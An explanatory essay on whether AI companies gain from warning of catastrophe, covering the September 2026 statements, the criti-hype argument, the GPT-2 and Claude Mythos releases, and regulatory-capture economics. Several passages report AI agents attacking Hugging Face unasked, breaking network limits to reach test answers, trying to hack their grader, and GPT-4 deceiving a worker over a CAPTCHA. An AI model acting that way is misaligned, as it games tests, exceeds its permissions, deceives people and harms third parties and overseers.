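# Do AI Companies Profit from Warning of Catastrophe? The Incentives and How to Judge Them

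## What AI companies have warned of, and the three questions this raises

A catastrophe warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Executives and researchers at the main frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general AI models, have issued many of these warnings over the years. These developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All of them are still building stronger systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

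People have long argued over why AI companies warn about the technology they build. Some critics think talk of extinction advertises the product, helps large companies get laws that suit them, or distracts from the harm AI does now. Other observers think the speakers mean what they say, and that the warnings cost their employers money.

### Warnings before September 2026

Fear of machines that escape human control is older than OpenAI, which began in 2015, or Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking regularly voiced it too, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. The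 paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents in machine-learning systems, a milder worry than extinction, but he was writing about AI's dangers five years before he had his own company to promote.

The warnings reached a wide public in 2023. That March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems. The signatories wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase the media scholar Michael Serazio quotes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google the same year to speak more freely about the dangers.

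On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The signatories listed in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include the chief executives of the three best-known frontier developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer. The industry was not unanimous, however, and the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that the executives came from Microsoft and Google but "notably not Meta".

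Many signatories had no AI company to promote, among them the climate scientist Alan Robock and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, so commercial interest cannot explain the whole list. The executives who did have one committed themselves to very little, because the sentence they signed contains no probability, date, explanation of how extinction would happen, or proposal for a law.

Amodei went into far more detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a January essay on the risks of powerful AI. In it, he also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI would begin to improve itself faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that each company is under too much competitive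 pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. He added that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also said that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press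 report published by Fortune.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "[W]e really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people who do it, not fake.

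News reports often treated these claims as the same, but they differ. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years to 2036, as a personal view. Hinton called Hubinger's number "not unreasonable" when asked about it on British television on 9 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

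Amodei published his own response to events, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on Saturday 12 September. In it he called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since roughly the summer. His second was that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They had also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would happen much sooner than the harm Hubinger forecast and be much less severe than extinction,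 although Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments removing legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but not to slowing down alone.

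Altman answered within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), and he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. A day later he said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also a major buyer of data-centre capacity from Musk. A slowdown might help Musk by giving his own models time to catch up, but it might also hurt him by reducing what Anthropic needs to buy.

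Hassabis also supported Amodei, but Jensen Huang did not. Huang heads Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry depends on, and he advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report that Slashdot excerpted in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

The warnings continued through the autumn. On 30 November Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The same day Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

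### What the companies have to gain or lose

Frontier developers spend money long before they earn it. Training a new model takes months on enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the developer has to reserve that computing capacity, or compute, well before any sales. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so they sell stakes in themselves to investors who expect much larger profits later.

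Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute. Its cash on hand would pay for about a sixth of that, and the rest has to come from future customers or new investors. One contract, with Musk's company xAI, reportedly costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

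Investors' opinion of the company is therefore worth a great deal. Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO* reports that a $65 billion funding round valued Anthropic at about $965 billion. A one per cent change in that valuation is worth nearly $10 billion to the shareholders, many of whom are staff. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the prospectus became public on 26 October. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was meanwhile describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

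Alarm can also seriously hurt such a company. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for compute would be in a bad position if the law stopped it from using that compute to train the models it had planned.

### Four kinds of warning

People with quite different interests issue these warnings, and in quite different settings.

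A chief executive who warns of catastrophe addresses investors, customers and legislators at once, and usually owns a large stake in the company. The forecast carries little legal risk, nobody can check it for years, and the executive can pair it with a remedy that benefits the firm. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay that way, as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf's related objection, which does not depend on bad faith, is that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed its chief executive proposed to regulate. But executives, unlike other speakers, can commit their companies to action, and outsiders will be able to see whether the promised evaluators arrive and what access they get.

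Employees have less influence over company policy and usually own shares in the company. Those who leave may lose some of those shares. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He said he gained nothing from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did keep his shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that racing would force it to. Resigning before his Anthropic shares vested is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. His account is stronger evidence of what his colleagues think, since he worked with them, than of what AI will do by 2030.

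A developer may also announce that a particular product is too dangerous to release, or to release yet. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos in 2026, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. The company delays income by doing this, but it also tells potential buyers how capable the product is. Because the claim is about an existing system, outsiders can test it once they get access to that model or an equally strong one.

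Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI points out that officers and directors sign such a document and large banks back it. US law also lets investors sue over important facts that a company left out. Lawyers therefore have reason to list even remote dangers, while a company selling shares has reason to describe them calmly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". The warning and its mild tone are therefore both weak evidence of how worried the company is.

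### Motive, effect and truth

Arguments about these warnings tend to mix up three questions: why the speaker gave the warning, what effect it had on the company (intended or not), and whether the danger is real.

Whether Hubinger believes his statement that AI could kill all humans, whether it benefits Anthropic financially, and whether it is true are separate questions. He could believe it, and investors could take it as a sign of a powerful product and pay more for Anthropic's shares, even if the danger is imaginary. He could also believe it and be right, while frightened customers leave. A colleague with no opinion on the matter could repeat the same words purely to impress investors, and that would not affect whether they are true. Each question has two possible answers, and none of the eight combinations is contradictory.

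The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus holds the first of these views. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon's and Hubinger's posts as good evidence of what people at the companies believe. But he rejects the extinction scenario and thinks a decade of such talk has made the frontier developers "wealthier and more powerful". Serazio takes a position only on the warnings' effect. He considers them part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and allows that the risk may still be real.

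Each question needs its own evidence. Evidence of motive includes what people said in private, what they believed before they could profit from it, and what they gave up. Evidence of effect includes funding rounds, share prices, contracts and laws. Whether the danger is real depends on how AI systems behave and whether anyone can control them, and a company's finances are weak evidence of either. A critic who shows that Anthropic profited from a warning has not shown that the warning is false. Sincerity doesn't show that a warning is true either, and Ball complains that much of the coverage in September 2026 overlooked this, with commentators assuming that the people who make the technology must know best and seldom asking what Coxon and Hubinger based their claims on.

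## The view that warnings advertise the product

Many people who doubted the warnings of September 2026 already believed that such warnings advertise the product. They argued that a company that calls its product capable of ending humanity is also telling investors and customers that nothing else on the market is as powerful.

### Criti-hype

The usual name for this suspicion is criti-hype, a term that Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, introduced in his 2021 Medium essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were academics, journalists and film-makers who believed technology firms' boasts but presented the technology as harmful rather than beneficial. The documentary *The Social Dilemma*, for instance, showed social media companies steering people's minds with great precision, which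 is roughly what those companies promised advertisers. Vinsel thought academics also benefited, because an alarming technology attracts funding to study its ethics.

The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar argument about Facebook, as Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recounts. Many people believed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election. Bernstein thought this belief helped Facebook, since advertisers want to buy from a company that can change minds.

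With AI, the sellers began making the alarming claims themselves. Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". The meaning of Vinsel's word "criti-hype" shifted as a result. Vinsel used it for something credulous outsiders do, often without meaning to help anyone. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Ioan Marc Jones, 2026), written for a campaign site, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that companies put out to promote their technology. This is a claim about a deliberate tactic, so it takes more evidence to establish.

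### The critics' case

In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna trace the overselling of AI to the 1950s. They say researchers such as Marvin Minsky won Cold War military funding with huge claims and little evidence, and they think today's companies do the same to raise their valuations. They argue that comparing machines to human minds inspires awe, which attracts investors who are afraid of missing out. In the second quarter of 2024, $27.1 billion of venture capital, nearly half the total, went to AI and machine learning. The extract is mostly about boasts, not warnings, but Bender connected the two in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' frightening statements belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy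 Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Three essays applied the argument to Coxon and Hubinger that autumn. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, wrote that tales of rogue agents and civilisational disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". Serazio made the argument about media and marketing described above. Richard Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, discussed the technology in the most detail. He did not doubt Coxon and Hubinger's sincerity, but thought they were confusing two meanings of the word "goal". Engineers may say that a language model has a goal when its outputs follow a regular pattern. In the extinction scenario, a goal is an inner cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour thinks criti-hype depends on people shifting from the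 first meaning to the second, which makes a program that continues text sound like a being with plans.

He applies this to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had relaxed the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests and connected them to software built for hacking, so in his view they followed its instructions and "Nothing went rogue". But by his own account, the models worked out that a Hugging Face server held the answers to their test and got around the limits on their network access to reach it. OpenAI had not asked them to attack that company. An AI agent can evidently do serious damage to a third party whether or not it has goals in Seymour's stricter sense, so his distinction doesn't settle how dangerous these systems are.

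In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same in its report *When AI builds itself*. Newport argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

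The comparison with Ford overlooks that a buyer can avoid a truck fire by choosing another make, while a customer who cancels Claude is hardly any safer from human extinction, which would kill people whether or not they subscribed. A warning that would ruin Ford might therefore lose Anthropic very few sales, which helps the advertising view.

Newport's two options also leave out a third that Seymour describes, in which the companies believe that less careful people will build the technology if they don't. This belief is convenient for the companies, but someone who holds it can sincerely warn about the technology and keep building it.

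Newport later put more weight on belief. In September, he guessed in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that a quasi-religious faith in superintelligence drives the companies to build agents that run for days without supervision. He thought they could drop this work with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", and accused them of "acting outside market interest". If he is right, the companies are taking these risks for reasons other than money, and it is harder to explain their warnings as salesmanship.

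### How the sales pitch would work

On this view, warnings advertise AI because people infer from its danger that it is powerful. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The inference is reasonable when the same skill is both dangerous and useful. In computer security, for example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a thief exploit them or help the owner fix them.

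Extinction is a less obvious selling point. In the scenario that worries Hubinger, AI escapes human control, and customers don't want a system that ignores instructions. Newport has compared giving hacking tools to unsupervised agents to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. Buyers wouldn't pay more for that kind of danger. A warning of extinction helps sell AI only if people conclude that the product is capable, and not that it is unreliable.

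The next claim is that so much power must have a vast market. But the company can sell that power only if the model is obedient enough to use and governments allow its sale. Investors may also have a simpler reason to expect a vast market. The writer Cory Doctorow, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, argues that AI companies promise investors software that can do people's jobs. Employers would pay the AI company half of what they save on wages. Doctorow calls this a $13 trillion growth story, and it requires competent software but no catastrophe. If this is why investors put money in, a catastrophe warning helps only by convincing them that the software is more competent than its sales and test results suggest.

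On this view, a vast market then justifies the valuation. Seymour's essay first appeared in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), with a caption describing a technology that could destroy everyone as "worth sinking a massive share of society's resources into". An investor could accept both the danger and the pitch. Suppose a warning persuades investors who had never considered the risk that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected value of their shares falls by a tenth, because they can't collect profits if everyone dies. But if the warning also persuades them that the company will be worth 11.1% more in the futures where people survive, the two effects cancel out (0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1). If the increase is larger than 11.1%, the company gains overall.

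This sum leaves out the chance of a ban, which a frightening warning makes more likely and which would also destroy much of the company's value. It also holds only if investors expect this company to win the market, because a warning about AI in general advertises every competitor's product too.

Seymour notes that AI companies' apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt their market valuations". This suggests that the warnings didn't badly frighten investors. It doesn't show that they attracted any, since the valuations might have been just as high, or higher, without the warnings.

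The warnings also bring free publicity. Jones thinks other companies would pay a high price for a tenth of the coverage AI executives get. But coverage is only worth paying for if it makes readers more likely to buy or invest, and Coxon's posts hardly endorsed either company. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular". Alarming announcements don't always get much attention, either. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, claims that no major news site put the announcement of Claude Mythos on its front page that day. He was complaining that the media neglect AI, so he had reason to choose a striking example, but the example fits poorly with the idea that fear guarantees headlines.

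Finally, a warning can make the company look responsible. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that "We are the responsible ones" is both a moral claim and a "competitive moat", meaning a lasting advantage over rivals. This works only if customers believe the company is safer than its competitors and choose it for that reason. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is unlikely to reassure them. In a post Newport quotes, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

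The same image may help a company recruit talented researchers who worry about AI, if they would rather work on it at a company that shares their worry. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so some people clearly wanted such an employer. But worried employees can also leave, as Coxon did.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a sentence or two for several paragraphs in a plausible style. OpenAI said it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI's concern was fake text rather than mass death, so the announcement was not a catastrophe warning in the sense used here.

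OpenAI held back the largest version, along with the training data and training code. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it trains. The company released a research paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave early access to several research groups, including teams at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, so they could study misuse.

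In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full-sized model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone with similar skills and a modest budget could have done the same, so withholding the model delayed outsiders' access by a few months at most.

The research groups found that OpenAI had some reason to worry. In one of the Cornell team's samples, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Yet when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

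OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, because its first commercial product didn't come out until June 2020. The company gained a great deal of attention, some of it from researchers who accused it of seeking publicity and preventing others from checking its work. Five months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

That sequence fits the advertising view, but an email about OpenAI gives some evidence of what Microsoft was thinking. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent it to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019, and it became public in 2024 during the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in AI. He was impressed by what language models could do, and he didn't need public warnings to notice it. GPT-2's quality may well have helped OpenAI win Microsoft's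 money, but the decision to withhold the model probably mattered much less.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic made a bigger claim about a much stronger model when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if attackers got hold of such a model.

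Anthropic therefore kept Mythos off the market and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair software. The eleven outside partners at launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

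Outsiders could check much of this, unlike a forecast of extinction. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The programs' maintainers fixed all of these flaws, which is strong evidence that they were real.

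For many flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its written description, a short code that identifies the exact text it was computed from. Once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written that text by April. This guards against inventing or improving discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't confirm the total of "thousands", which in April was still Anthropic's own count.

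Simon Willison took Anthropic's side on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But two weeks later, on Ashlee Vance's podcast Core Memory, Sam Altman called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head and offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

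If the $100 million in Altman's joke referred to Project Glasswing, he was wrong about who was paying, because that was the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away. His point was stronger about what came next. Companies often give away a product to win customers, and Anthropic had already set a price for continued use of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

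Altman was also a competitor promoting his own company's approach. In the same interview he said that OpenAI would lean towards giving more people access to powerful technology. He also took public fear seriously. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that after someone firebombed his home that month, he wrote that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse. Approved users got a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. The unofficial site mythos.one lists both at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 40% of what Anthropic had planned to charge for the preview. Later versions of Fable and Mythos were a single model with different safeguards, according to the site's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.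 In October Anthropic offered security professionals three levels of access.

Anthropic now divided its customers by whether they were approved to use the more dangerous version, but it charged both groups the same price per token. Its clearest gain was a working relationship with some of the world's largest companies on their most sensitive software. Its valuation also rose from $380 billion in February to about $965 billion by the time it filed to go public in June, though much else happened to the business in those months.

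Both releases drew attention to a model's abilities, as the advertising view would predict. But the claim that Mythos was dangerous was not one of the "unsubstantiated" claims that Bender criticises. The restriction in April 2026 was probably both useful publicity and a sensible precaution.

### Predictions that could fail

If companies warn to raise money, their warnings should cluster before funding rounds. The New Republic points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January, and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". Seventeen days is a short time to arrange a deal of that size, so the essay probably did not start the negotiations, though it could have encouraged investors who were still deciding.

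The timing could also be a coincidence, so one striking pair of dates is very weak evidence. If a company issued two warnings a month at random, the chance of at least one in the 17 days before any given date would be about 68%. (About 1.13 warnings are expected in 17 days, and the chance of none is e^−1.13, or 32%.) A company that warns often will usually have warned recently when it raises money. To test the prediction, someone would have to list all of a company's warnings over several years and see whether they became more frequent before funding rounds. The count should leave out warnings that the company did not choose to make, such as Coxon's resignation.

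If warnings work as advertising, rivals should also copy them. OpenAI seemed to do this with its Astra slowdown in August 2026, four months after Altman had mocked Anthropic for something similar. But if Astra had become about as capable as Anthropic's model, OpenAI would have had the same reason for caution. Companies with weaker models are a better test, because they have the most to gain from seeming dangerous and need only claim to be. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and Nvidia's Huang wants the industry to move faster. If fear sells as well as the critics think, these companies would have good reason to issue warnings too.

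If warnings sell the product, companies should also use fear in their paid advertising. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he found include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In their advertisements, the companies offer to organise people's book clubs and write their children's fan letters. Perhaps companies aim the commercials at consumers and the warnings at investors. In that case, Anthropic's share prospectus should have emphasised the danger. On Mowshowitz's reading it played the danger down, but this is weak evidence against the theory because lawyers influence what a prospectus says.

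The critics have a stronger case on exaggeration. A company that uses danger as advertising would be expected to make its models sound more dangerous than they are, and OpenAI did this at least once. In the document it published with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI described how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then repeated the story to large audiences. Quanta Magazine suggests that OpenAI may have told it this way because such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission could have been careless, but it made the model seem more independent than it was, and OpenAI did not have to publish the story.

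Evidence about timing or exaggeration can help show whether companies warn in order to sell, but it is irrelevant to Serazio's claim, which is only about the warnings' effect. Disproving that claim would require evidence about how investors and customers respond to the warnings.

Some critics of the AI industry think the argument that warnings are advertising hurts their own side. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they consider "dangerously inadequate" for understanding AI. They worry about jobs, surveillance of people's speech and the politics of the technology companies, and think that people who dismiss AI as hype will be badly prepared to resist what it is already doing.

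## The view that warnings win rules that favour large companies

A warning can profit a company even if it impresses no customers or investors, by helping to persuade legislators to pass a law that hurts the company's competitors more than it hurts the company. Critics of the frontier developers call this regulatory capture, an idea decades older than the companies. The term means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

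### How an industry can gain from regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. This contradicts the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

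Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new companies, which then take a share of it. A rule that limits entry keeps the gains for the companies already in the business. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its founding in 1938. Industries also use the law against substitutes for their product. In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

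Stigler also noticed that politicians listen to small companies more than their market share would justify. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest 3.8%.

Later economists thought Stigler had gone too far, and an essay in ProMarket cites his most famous sentence as the main example. According to Conversable Economist (2022), Sam Peltzman kept Stigler's insight but softened it, pointing out that a rule can benefit the public on balance and still burden small firms most. American law, for instance, requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established companies can afford far better than small innovators. A law that favours large AI companies could therefore also be a good law.

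Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might prefer this method to a price war. A large company that sells below cost to ruin a small one loses money faster than the small one does, and may never earn it back. If it raises the rival's costs instead, it gains at once, even if the rival survives. They noted that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that backs it.

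Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. When the small companies' costs rise, they produce less, the market price goes up, and the dominant company sells at the higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in what it costs the small companies to make one more unit. The dominant company's market share is σ. How strongly buyers respond to a change in price is ε, and how strongly the small companies' output responds is η. Suppose the dominant company has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. The right-hand side is then ΔMC ÷ 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the small companies' cost per unit raises the price by $4, so the dominant company gains as long as the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If buyers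 can easily do without the product, ε is large, so the price hardly rises and the strategy fails.

None of this explains why the public would put up with such rules. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had gone to work for the government in the 1970s expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in abolishing expensive rules. He compared this to support for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their competitors. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

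The Baptists in this story are sincere, and they may be right about alcohol. Yandle's theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, but it offers no way to judge whether the rule is a good idea.

### A cost of $5 million a year

Salop and Scheffman's formula concerns costs that grow with each unit sold. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that most theoretical work on the subject also focuses on such costs. But much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and people to write reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Fixed costs hurt a small company by reducing its profit until it closes, or by discouraging its founders from starting it.

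Suppose a law costs every AI company $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 25% for a company with sales of $20 million. If both previously kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, the law turns the small company's $4 million profit into a $1 million loss and cuts the large company's $2 billion profit by 0.25%.

The large company doesn't necessarily gain, though. If the small company closes and all its customers move to the large one, the large company earns an extra $4 million at the same profit margin, less than the $5 million it now spends on compliance. It would have to take over the customers of two such rivals to profit from the law. The law is worth much more to it if one of the companies that closes, or never starts, would have grown into a serious competitor.

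An exemption for small companies changes the result, because the law then raises costs only for their larger rivals. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the company with $20 million pays nothing and the one with $10 billion still pays its $5 million. The largest companies keep a slight advantage over medium-sized ones. For a company just over the threshold, $5 million is 1% of revenue, though a start-up that has grown that big can afford it.

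Legislators can also set the threshold by what a model can do, or by how much computing went into training it. A start-up with rich investors and few sales might train a very powerful model, and a capability threshold would cover that company even though a revenue threshold would exempt it.

### The accusations

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z invests in start-ups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence extinction statement. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. He said the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial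 crisis, since the biggest banks were much larger in 2023 than in 2008. Peltzman thought the act's costs had led many smaller banks to leave the business, which lends Andreessen's example some support.

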